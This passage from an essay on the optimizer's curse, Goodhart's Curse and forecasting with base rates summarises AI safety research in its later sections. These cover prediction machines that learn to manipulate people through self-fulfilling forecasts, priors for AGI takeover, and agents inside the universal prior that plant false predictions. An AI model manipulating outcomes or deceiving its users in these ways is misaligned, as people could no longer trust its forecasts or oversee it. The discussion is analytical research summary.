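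The curse is weaker when the options differ a lot, because errors then rarely change which one looks best. If the three investments are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and if they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it is 0.07. (The original paper gave 0.22 and zero because of a simulation mistake, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.) Errors that all the estimates share also do less harm. If a company compares several ways to develop an oil field using the same inflated estimate of the oil in it, every plan looks too good, but that error doesn't lead the company to choose the most overrated plan.

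In most real searches, some options are better than others. Suppose the options' true values and the errors in estimating them both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Options searched | Average estimate for the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The wider search is worth doing because it finds an option worth 2.7 instead of 1.8, but it also increases the agent's overestimate by 0.9.

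### The correction and what it assumes

In this example the agent should halve every estimate. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, and both come from the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the total.

More generally, suppose true values have an average of m and a variance of τ², and errors have a variance of σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v given an estimate V is proportional to:

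exp(−(v − m)²/2τ² − (V − v)²/2σ²)

This is a normal distribution, so its average is at its peak, where (v − m)/τ² = (V − v)/σ². Solving for v gives the corrected estimate:

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

This is shrinkage again, and it works because it replaces each raw estimate with the average true value of options that have that estimate. The raw estimates are unbiased for a given true value, so options truly worth 2 have estimates that average 2. But the agent has to choose without knowing the true values, and options with an estimate of 2 are worth 1 on average. The corrected figure already accounts for this, so picking the highest one introduces no further bias.

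All this assumes that the agent has the right prior. If it thinks the standard deviation of true values is 2 when it is really 1, it will multiply its estimates by 0.8 instead of 0.5. It will expect the option that looks best out of 100 to be worth 2.8 and get 1.8. With 10,000 options it will expect 4.4 and get 2.7, so a wider search increases the remaining disappointment. An agent that follows Bayes' rule never expects to be disappointed, whatever its prior, so it can't find this mistake by checking its own calculations.

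The agent could find the mistake from the spread of the estimates, as James and Stein's method does, and a wide search provides plenty of estimates. But the agent still has to know how large its errors are, and the estimates provide much more information about typical options than about the extreme ones it will choose from.

When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the correction can change which option an agent chooses as well as its forecast. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky imagines five actions worth $10 each, which an agent estimates with a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of $100. An agent that relies on the raw estimates will choose one of the bad actions about 90% of the time. The highest estimate among the bad actions averages $96, compared with about $12 among the good ones. Applying a normal prior with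 the mean (−$5) and standard deviation ($15) of the ten true values lowers the $96 to about −$3 and leaves the $12 almost unchanged.

Ben-Haim asks where an agent would get these distributions. He suggests instead choosing the option that would remain acceptable under the largest error. With a minimum of $0, the good action's estimate is 6 standard deviations above the minimum and the bad one's is about 1, so this rule also picks the good action. It needs a minimum and the size of the errors, but no prior on true values. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the rule picks the highest one, and it doesn't determine how much the agent should discount that estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* also argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when funders understand their options poorly. That may be true, but a funder who takes the estimates at face value is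 acting as if their errors were negligible.

### Looking for mistakes in market prices

A forecaster can run into the optimizer's curse even when it isn't choosing between projects. Suppose an agent compares its own probabilities with the prices of 10,000 contracts, each of which pays out if some event happens, and buys the one that looks most underpriced. Suppose also that the prices are near 50%, that the market's errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the agent's errors are independent of the market's and have a standard deviation of 4 points.

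The market's errors have a variance of 4 and the agent's have a variance of 16, so the differences between their estimates have a variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The contract that looks most underpriced will therefore seem about 17 points too cheap. But the market's errors account for only 4/20 of the variance, so the contract is only about 3.4 points too cheap. If trading costs 5 points, the agent loses money on average by buying it.

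The agent could instead treat the market price as its prior and move a fifth of the way towards its own estimate. A more accurate agent should move further. If its errors had a standard deviation of only 1 point, it would be more accurate than the market, but it should still move only 80% of the way. The best contract would look 8.6 points too cheap to this agent and really be 6.9 points too cheap, which is enough to cover the trading costs.

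The same thing happens when a forecaster tries many models on past data. Suppose someone tests 1,000 models on 100 old yes-or-no questions, and every model is guessing. The best one will get about 66 questions right, but it will get only about 50 right on 100 new questions.

Testing the chosen model on questions that weren't used to choose it gives an unbiased measure of its accuracy. The measure becomes biased if the forecaster keeps testing models on the same questions until one does well, because the forecaster is then selecting for luck. A more capable forecaster can invent more models, so it will use up a fixed set of questions faster. If only ten comparable events have ever happened, there may be no questions to spare for a test.

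### Karnofsky's argument about rough estimates

The choice of prior was central to a dispute about charities. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised donors who rank charities by rough calculations of how much good each dollar does. He argued that they should first adjust each estimate towards a prior, with larger adjustments for rougher estimates.

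Karnofsky compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. He applies a formula from the website BeerAdvocate, which in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The formula gives the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70. Karnofsky notes that the site gave no reason for choosing ten. He believed the site had once used a higher number, and that lowering it had moved lesser-known beers past the mainstream ones at the top of the list.

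He then applies the normal-distribution formula to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people. A donor who gives the threat even a 0.01% chance of being real can be made to pay, as long as the stranger names a large enough number. Karnofsky supposes that the value of our actions has a prior average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an action with a claimed value of X has an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is then:

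X/(X² + 1)

A claim of 1 has a corrected value of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Above 1, larger threats give less reason to pay the stranger. This depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 for every claim, a claim of X would have a corrected value of X/101, and larger threats would deserve more weight.

In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, but said that the right prior in cases like the mugging is neither normal nor log-normal (a log-normal variable is one whose logarithm is normally distributed). Karnofsky answered that a log-normal prior was a more reasonable approximation there than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it.

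The shape of the prior matters more when the evidence is better. A second prior could give 99.9% weight to Karnofsky's distribution and 0.1% to a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 100. If a stranger claims a value of 100 with an error of 100, the corrected value is 0.01 under Karnofsky's prior and about 0.06 under the mixture, so neither gives much reason to pay. If a careful study finds a value of 100 with an error of 10, the corrected value is about 1 under Karnofsky's prior, under which a true value near 100 is practically impossible, but 99 under the mixture. Ord's objection therefore matters much more for a charity with good evidence of an extraordinary effect than for muggers, where it matters little.

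Another commenter, David Barry, showed that the spread of the prior matters too. He took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this was better than 95% of charities in the field. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one spends about $4,500 per life saved. If they differ only by a factor of 10, it spends about $260. (Barry later noted that he should also have adjusted the $100 estimate itself.)

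Karnofsky didn't think anyone could write down a good prior for charities, and preferred to rely on intuitions from many kinds of experience. He admitted that this could become an excuse for believing what one wants. He also gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported. This fits the formula, because averaging independent estimates reduces the error variance, so less shrinkage is needed.

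### Goodhart's Curse

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, Yudkowsky mentions that IBM once paid programmers for each line of code, which gave them a reason to write long programs. He calls the combination of this law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's Curse". An agent that searches for the highest score on some measure will tend to find options whose scores most exceed their real value to people.

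Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with powerful AI systems whose goals people have specified imperfectly. He argues that such a system may not stay cautious even if it treats its goal as an uncertain estimate of what people value, because someone still has to define what it is estimating. In his example, the definition refers to human brains in a slightly wrong way. The system is careful while it knows little about brains, but after scanning one it becomes certain that it should give everyone heroin.

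He makes a similar objection to the Bayesian correction, which assumes that the agent's prior and its estimates of its own errors are perfect. A wide enough search will find the options for which they are wrong. Suppose that in the earlier example 1% of options have errors with a standard deviation of 3, but the agent thinks all its errors have a standard deviation of 1 and halves every estimate. Here is how its pick turns out:

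| Options searched | Chance that the pick is one of the 1% | Value the agent expects | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | about 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 98% | about 4.0 | 0.85 |

The agent correctly judges how large its errors are likely to be for 99% of the options. It still does worse when it searches 10,000 options than when it searches 100, because the wider search nearly always leads it to choose one of the options whose likely error it has misjudged.

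Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has stated exactly when Goodhart's Curse applies. He notes that if the measure and the true value are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest measure is still the best strategy and will probably find something very good. Whether that holds for other distributions depends largely on how common extreme errors are.

### When errors have heavier tails than true values

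A distribution has heavy tails if values far from the average are relatively common. If errors are normally distributed, an error more than 5 standard deviations from zero occurs about once in 1.7 million estimates. The rate rises to about once in 1,200 for a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, and about once in 310 for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails fall off even more slowly.

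In the table below, the true values are still normally distributed, and all three kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1. The agent always picks the highest raw estimate.

| Errors | Best of 100: estimate | Best of 100: true value | Best of 10,000: estimate | Best of 10,000: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Laplace | 3.9 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Student's t | 4.3 | 1.2 | 17 | 0.3 |

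Searching a hundred times as many options barely improves the agent's choice when errors follow a Laplace distribution, and makes it much worse when they follow a Student's t distribution. An estimate of 17 requires either an exceptionally good option or an exceptionally large error, and such errors are far more common, so the agent picks an option that is close to average.

An agent that knew the distribution of its errors could avoid this. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution, the expected true value rises with the estimate until the estimate reaches about 3, and then falls. The agent should therefore pass over the option that looks worth 17 and choose one that looks worth about 3, which will be worth about 1.5 on average. Halving every estimate would not help, because the options would stay in the same order.

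The conclusion reverses if the true values have heavier tails than the errors. With normal errors and true values that follow the Student's t distribution, the best of 10,000 options still has an estimated value of about 17, but only about 0.3 of that is error. A forecaster looking for rare successes, such as start-ups that grow a thousandfold, might be in this position. To decide how far to trust an exceptional estimate, it first needs to know whether exceptional successes are more common than exceptional errors, which is a question about base rates.

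### Whether smaller errors are enough

A highly capable agent searches more options than a person would, but it also estimates each one more accurately. The gain in accuracy needed to offset the larger search depends on the kind of error the agent makes.

For normal errors, let σ be their standard deviation, with true values still having a standard deviation of 1. If M is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected disappointment from the best of n options is:

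M × σ²/√(1 + σ²)

With 100 options and σ = 1, this is 1.8. To keep it there, the agent's errors must shrink as follows:

| Options searched | Required σ | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 24% |
| 1 million | 0.66 | 34% |
| 1 billion | 0.58 | 42% |

So an agent that searches ten million times as many options needs errors only 42% smaller, which it could achieve by taking three times as many independent measurements of each option. For errors like these, the reply that capable agents are more accurate seems right, and they will also find better options.

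The reply is much weaker for heavy-tailed errors. With the Student's t distribution, the largest error grows roughly with the cube root of the number of options. Searching a hundred times as many options makes the largest error about 4.6 times as large. To keep it the same size, the agent would have to shrink all its errors by about 78%. If it searched ten million times as many options, it would have to shrink them by more than 99%.

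Errors that add up from many small, independent causes tend to be roughly normally distributed, but a bug, a misread unit or a wrong theory can produce far larger ones. A capable agent will presumably make fewer of these large errors but still make some. It can also check its best candidates before acting, as a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends. A fresh estimate of the option that looked worth 17 will usually come out near its true value of 0.3, if its errors are independent of those in the first estimate. If the agent reuses a faulty model that produced the first estimate, it could easily get 17 again.

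## Forecasters that can change the outcome

Once a capable agent has found a plan that survives its checks, it can change the odds by carrying the plan out. This suggests another argument against base rates, the steering argument. Base rates come from cases where weaker agents made the decisions. A strong enough optimiser brings about outcomes that used to be rare, so past frequencies don't limit what it can achieve, and it can forecast success without consulting them.

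Before 1997, no machine had won a chess match against a reigning world champion, so a forecaster who relied on that record would have given IBM's Deep Blue almost no chance against Garry Kasparov. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) reports that Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in 1997.

The novelist Vernor Vinge thought the problem went well beyond games. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him nobody could write it. Vinge came to believe that creating minds greater than our own would bring history to "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

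These are good reasons to distrust old reference classes, but they don't support the steering argument's further conclusion that the agent can do without a prior. Anyone who applies a new model still has to decide how likely each outcome is under it.

### What the agent still has to estimate

We can write the probability of an outcome as a sum over the actions someone might take:

P(outcome) = sum of P(action) × P(outcome given that action)

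A base rate from past cases reflects the actions that earlier agents usually took. An agent that has settled on an unusual action knows what it will do, so it can ignore how often others chose it. It still has to estimate the probability of the outcome given its action.

Suppose a highly capable agent took over Kahneman's textbook project. The 60% completion rate for ordinary teams would be little help in forecasting its success, because those teams had nobody as capable hiring writers and negotiating with the ministry. If the agent's plan had ten steps, each with a 98% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the whole plan would have about an 82% chance. To estimate the chance for each step, the agent would still need base rates, such as how often writers deliver on time and how often officials keep agreements, but these would fit its case better than the 60% rate.

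The plan could also fail for a reason the agent didn't think of. The agent's own record is probably the best evidence about this. If none of its last 20 plans failed in this way, the chance of an unforeseen failure is 1/22, or 4.5%, under a Beta(1, 1) prior and 1/120, or 0.8%, under a Beta(1, 99) prior. The agent should also allow for the optimizer's curse, since it chose this plan for its high estimated chance of success.

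Success may also depend on who is trying to stop the agent. Chess players forecast results with Elo ratings, which are numbers calculated from past games. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game (counting a draw as half a point) is:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

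Expected score depends only on the difference in ratings, so two equally rated opponents each have an expected score of 50%, whether they are beginners or the strongest programs in the world. Kasparov's 2003 match against the program Deep Junior ended 3–3.

Elo ratings are a better guide than the record of machines against champions because they compare players by relative strength. They still come from past results, and a program that has never played anyone needs a starting rating, which is a prior. An agent with no serious rivals might have an advantage of about 800 points in everything it does. But if its competitors in business or war have AI systems of similar strength, we can't predict who will win from its superiority to past humans.

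### Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how strongly an agent has steered events. Rank the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Then find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have happened without the agent, and convert it into bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good, without the agent)

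If the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent gets is 1 in 1,048,576 (2^20), the agent has exerted 20 bits of optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the same definition, under which an agent that gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has exerted 2 bits, because the probability of doing at least that well is 2 in 8, or 1 in 2^2.

This formula requires a baseline distribution, which Yudkowsky calls a "prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it isn't clear what it means to say that a result would take a million random tries. Suppose an agent builds a company worth $1 billion. If 1 in 1,048,576 new companies gets that far, the agent has exerted 20 bits of optimisation. If we compare the company only with those that had venture capital, and 1 in 128 of those gets that far,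 the agent has exerted 7 bits. We need to choose a reference class even to measure how far the agent has departed from past frequencies.

Yudkowsky also argues that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter replied that we should compare how probable the outcome is with an optimiser and without one. If any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits of optimisation, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though chance alone would do this well only once in 1,024 times. The commenter is right, because this comparison is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

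Another commenter pointed out that agents can steer outcomes more in some domains than in others. They can do so a lot in chess, a little in blackjack and not at all on a fair roulette wheel. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a bet on a single number wins 2.7% of the time, and this base rate applies to every agent that can't tamper with the wheel or predict where the ball will land.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

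A forecaster can also change an outcome just by publishing a forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of models whose predictions affect the data used to test them. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. They proved that repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, "weakly enough" means that changing the forecast by 1 percentage point changes the true probability by less than 1 point.

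A base rate measured when nobody published forecasts can become wrong once a forecast changes people's behavior. Suppose a road is congested on 80% of mornings without a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers the true chance of congestion by half a point because some drivers stay away. If the forecaster publishes the old base rate of 80%, only 40% of mornings will be congested. Publishing 40% brings the true figure to 60%, and publishing 60% brings it to 50%. If the forecaster keeps updating like this, the forecast will settle at about 53%, where it matches the result.

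If people respond more strongly to a forecast, there may be more than one stable forecast. Suppose a regulator publishes the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is higher, they hurry to the bank and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate, each with an expected Brier score of 0.0475.

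The past frequency of runs doesn't help the regulator choose between publishing 5% and 95%. If earlier regulators published low forecasts for 90% of banks and high forecasts for the rest, runs would have happened at 14% of banks (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%). But publishing 14% would keep depositors calm, so the true chance would be 5%. The 14% figure mostly reflects which forecasts earlier regulators chose to publish. The regulator can still use past cases to learn that runs follow 5% of low forecasts and 95% of high ones. The choice then depends on which outcome the regulator wants, so any sensible regulator would publish 5%.

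A forecaster that cared only about its score might choose a forecast that would cause a bank run. If runs followed high forecasts 97% of the time, publishing 97% would have an expected Brier score of 0.029, which is better than the 0.048 for publishing 5%.

Credit scores may have a similar effect. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale's argument that labelling someone a credit risk raises their borrowing costs and so makes insolvency more likely. If so, a lender who checked the scores against later defaults would overestimate how well the scores had identified people who were already likely to default.

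*Predicting perverse donors*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows how far feedback can move a forecast. A donor plans to give a charity £1,000,000 but first asks the charity to predict the gift. The donor will then give £1 less than predicted, with a minimum of £0. The only accurate prediction is therefore £0, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The £1,000,000 the donor originally planned to give has no effect on either prediction.

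The result is so extreme because each extra pound in the prediction adds a full pound to the gift. If the donor instead gives £100,000 plus 90% of the prediction, the only accurate prediction is £1,000,000. If the donor then perversely gives £1 less, the accurate prediction falls by £10. With a gift of £1,000 plus 99.9% of the prediction, giving £1 less lowers it by £1,000. Armstrong doubts that many real donors are so sensitive to predictions. He thinks most real self-fulfilling predictions concern events that could easily have gone either way.

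Armstrong is more worried about predictions that give people new ideas. In one of his examples, the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year in profit asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may give up and close the company. If the answer is $10 million, the owner may look for the one project that might earn that much and put everything into it. The company's past profits would be a poor guide to either result.

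Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a man called Bob who does the opposite of any prediction he sees. A machine can predict his actions with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the predictions. If it has to show him a probability, he will do whatever it rates as less likely, as in Putnam's method for defeating a predictor.

Complete knowledge wouldn't solve the problem. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe. It is still physically possible to build a device that acts against any prediction this intelligence reveals to it.

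A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested asking what would happen if the AI system gave no answer. Bob's behavior is highly predictable in that case, and frequencies from before anyone published forecasts become relevant again. But the answer may be less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after they read it. Checking such forecasts would also require keeping some of them secret until the outcome was known.

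### A machine trained only to be accurate

A forecasting system might learn to influence events even if nobody designed it to. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) explores this possibility. In it, the people behind a powerful prediction machine argue about whether training it for accuracy will lead it to make self-fulfilling predictions.

When a machine's forecast can change the outcome, the forecast it settles on depends a lot on how it chooses. Suppose an event has a 50% chance if the machine forecasts 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.8 points. If the machine repeatedly adjusts its forecast to match the latest results, it will end up at 50%, the only forecast that equals the true chance it produces. The expected Brier score there is 0.25. If the machine instead tries many forecasts and keeps the one with the best score,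 it will choose 100% (or 0%, which does equally well). Forecasting 100% raises the true chance to only 90%, so the forecast is wrong by 10 points, but its expected score is 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that the machine would make self-fulfilling predictions by default. He imagined that it would model most of the world roughly and add detail only where this improved its predictions, so it might never model itself closely enough to work out the effects of those predictions. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, he warned that even a rough model of itself could lead to self-fulfilling predictions if the machine believed in superpredictors. For example, if it had read that machines of its kind are never wrong, it might expect whatever it announced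 to come true, and could then announce almost anything.

Armstrong thinks a predictor could also learn to manipulate people gradually. Even ordinary forecasts slightly change what people do, so training would reward forecasts that happened to make themselves true. This seems plausible when the same system makes many forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Training on past events the system can't influence would avoid this reward, although the system might still learn about self-fulfilling predictions another way.

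### Predicting a stronger agent

Other forecasters may also have to predict what a strong agent will do. As they become more convinced of the agent's ability, they become less sure of its next action and more sure of the final result, which Arbital calls "Vingean uncertainty". If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play chess as well as it does, but you can expect it to win without knowing its moves.

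Arbital describes an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If you give bad moves a total probability of 10% each turn, RandomBlue has about a 98.5% chance of making at least one in 40 turns. Deep Blue may make almost none, because much of the probability you gave to bad moves came from not knowing they were bad.

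If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you have probably missed something, so you should expect a worse result than you did before the move. If RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, makes the same move, you should expect to win sooner. The move gives you different evidence in the two games because you started with different beliefs about how your opponent chooses moves.

Forecasting the result this way requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve, which is easy in chess. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a powerful agent wants a merger to go ahead and a 30% chance that it wants to stop it. If the agent gets its way 95% of the time, the probability of the merger is:

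0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%

If the agent always gets its way, the probability of the merger is 70%, the forecaster's prior that the agent wants it. Consistent with the steering argument, the usual success rate of mergers no longer matters, but the forecast now depends completely on a prior about the agent's goals. Evidence such as the agent's earlier choices could improve that prior. Arbital also notes that we might recognise that an alien machine was collecting energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for, so forecasters can sometimes predict an agent's methods before they know its goals.

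### Reference classes for AI takeover

Forecasts about whether AI systems will take control from humans depend more than most on the behaviour of a stronger agent. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past cases that might provide a prior for the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. The reference classes include newly dominant species, alleged threats of human extinction, major inventions, governments and corporations, current AI systems and defective products.

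The class of newly dominant species is a direct response to the steering argument, because it consists of cases where a more capable agent arrived. Freitas-Groff gives it the most weight. About half of the species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, as did 67% of the genera, the broader groups to which species belong. Other apes and primates are also intelligent and, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, have caused no extinctions. Averaging over them gives much lower rates:

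| Reference class for the newcomer | Megafauna species lost per newcomer | Megafauna genera lost per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 50% | 67% |
| Great apes, including humans | 6.3% | 16.8% |
| All primates, including humans | 0.11% | 0.93% |

The first column of the table averages over species of newcomer and the second over genera. All the figures come from the same wave of extinctions. The estimate is 50% if we compare superhuman AGI with humans and 0.11% if we compare it with a typical primate. Using any of these figures as the probability of human extinction also assumes that humans are about as vulnerable as a randomly chosen large animal.

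Other estimates are based on past inventions. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on the rate. After n threatening inventions that didn't cause extinction, the estimated probability that the next one will is 0.5/(n + 1). That is 4.5% after 10 inventions and 0.6% after 80, so the estimate depends heavily on which past inventions count as threatening. It also depends on the prior, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges.

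Freitas-Groff finds priors for AGI causing human extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Over 50 years, the weighted arithmetic mean of the reference classes is about 3.8% and the weighted geometric mean is about 0.03%, so the choice of mean changes the answer by a factor of more than 100. For the share of current human resources that AGI would control, the priors range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%.

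Freitas-Groff replies to the complaint about "reference class tennis" that some classes are more plausible than others, and that their spread can show what range is reasonable. What seems most useful is that listing the classes also shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low probability. The best-matching class contains only one species that caused mass extinctions, so the exercise can't settle the probability, but it does show that people who expect catastrophe are giving a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals.

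Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and encourages readers to adjust the results. The human record might understate the danger if AGI can improve itself, or overstate it because humans may get to design AGI, whereas mammoths did not design humans.

### Guessing who wrote a text

A language model can face a similar problem when it predicts text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers using such a model purely as a predictor. A user might give it the title of an excellent future paper on AI safety and have it predict the rest. A good predictor would have to consider who probably wrote the paper. If the likely author is a powerful AI system with harmful goals, an accurate prediction would be the text this system would write.

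Suppose a paper this good is 100 times as likely to come from an AI system as from a human. If the predictor's prior for AI authorship is 1%, the posterior is about 50%, while a prior of 0.01% gives a posterior of about 1%. Asking for a more impressive paper raises the likelihood ratio and so makes AI authorship more probable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing circumstances in which a human author is more likely, which lowers the prior odds of AI authorship.

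An old base rate could mislead a model. For example, almost no research papers from before 2020 have an AI author, so a model that took its prior from those papers would underestimate the share of papers with an AI author in later years. It would need to forecast how that share changes over time and would still need a prior for each date.

### Agents inside the universal prior

Agents might even be able to change the prior. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents could deliberately influence the universal prior, Solomonoff's prior that favours shorter programs. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument at greater length.

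The universal prior does not penalize programs for long running times. A short program could therefore simulate a universe with simple laws until intelligent beings evolve, then output a signal that those beings control. The beings might realize that someone in another universe is using the universal prior to make decisions. They could match their signal to that person's observations so that their program gains weight, then send a false prediction before an important decision.

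Xu guesses that describing a suitable universe and signal takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He thinks the observations available to someone making an important decision would contain about a million bytes of information, so every program that fits them would be at least that long. The beings could also ignore universes and decisions where they had little to gain. Xu estimates that choosing their targets could multiply their influence by between a million and a billion, and that concentrating on important decisions could multiply it by another 1,000.

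Under the universal prior, multiplying influence by that much has about the same effect as making a program 30 to 40 bits shorter. This could be decisive if an honest program were otherwise about the same length, but it wouldn't be nearly enough if the honest program were 100 bits shorter. Nobody knows how the lengths compare, so Xu's numbers only illustrate how the argument could work.

One objection is that a program that predicts well and then deceives must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the program doesn't need instructions to deceive, because it only has to describe a universe whose inhabitants would come up with the plan themselves.

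Solomonoff's error bound doesn't rule this out either, because it allows a few serious errors, which could come at moments that matter. The bound does limit how often the beings can succeed, because their program loses weight whenever it gives a low probability to what actually happens and an honest program gives a higher one.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so beings inside a computer program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but people with limited time would probably prefer a method that favours fast programs. A program that has to simulate a universe before it makes a prediction is very slow, so that method would give it little weight. On this view, the beings can influence only the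 universal prior, which nobody uses.

A commenter replied that someone can influence a process without being able to reproduce it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and can exploit this without copying the government. The commenter also defended studying an idealised predictor first and correcting for practical differences later. Nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations leave out the thing that determines the result. An engineer who ignores the thin layer of slow air around a wing, for example, will badly miscalculate the forces on it.

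The argument has gained some support since then. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks it doesn't depend much on Solomonoff's method and a more general argument can replace it. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, still has many reservations but now takes it more seriously, because Solomonoff's predictor doesn't account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and other agents might exploit this error.

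A commenter on Wyeth's post described the danger in terms of ordinary Bayesian beliefs. An agent is in trouble if it thinks it is more likely to be in a world where somebody is faking its observations to influence it than in the world it takes to be real. But nobody would fake them without expecting to gain some influence. The probability that they are fake therefore depends partly on how the agent would react, much as the probability of the bank run depends on the forecast.

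## How much skill can add to a base rate

When nobody is manipulating the outcome or the evidence, a forecaster can beat the base rate only by telling likely cases from unlikely ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to measure this. He split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the base rate. The other two parts come from grouping the forecasts by stated probability and finding how often the event happened in each group. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and that frequency. Resolution is the average squared difference between that frequency and the base rate. The last term, b(1 − b), is the variance set by the base rate and equals the score of someone who always states the base rate.

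In the town with the barometer, half the days have a 5% chance of rain and the other half have a 35% chance.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | b(1 − b) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Says 5% and 35% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1375 |
| Exaggerates, saying 0% and 50% | 0.0125 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Reads the barometer backwards | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.2275 |

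The last three forecasters have the same resolution because they separate the same two groups of days. Anyone with a record of the backward forecasts could swap the two numbers and score 0.1375. Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can't improve resolution. To improve resolution, a forecaster needs to get better evidence or get more out of the evidence it has.

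The formula needs enough forecasts in each group. If every forecast is a different number, each group contains one event, so its frequency is 0% or 100% and the formula gives the highest possible resolution. Researchers usually round forecasts to avoid this, but *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that the resulting estimates are still biased.

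### The finest class the evidence can distinguish

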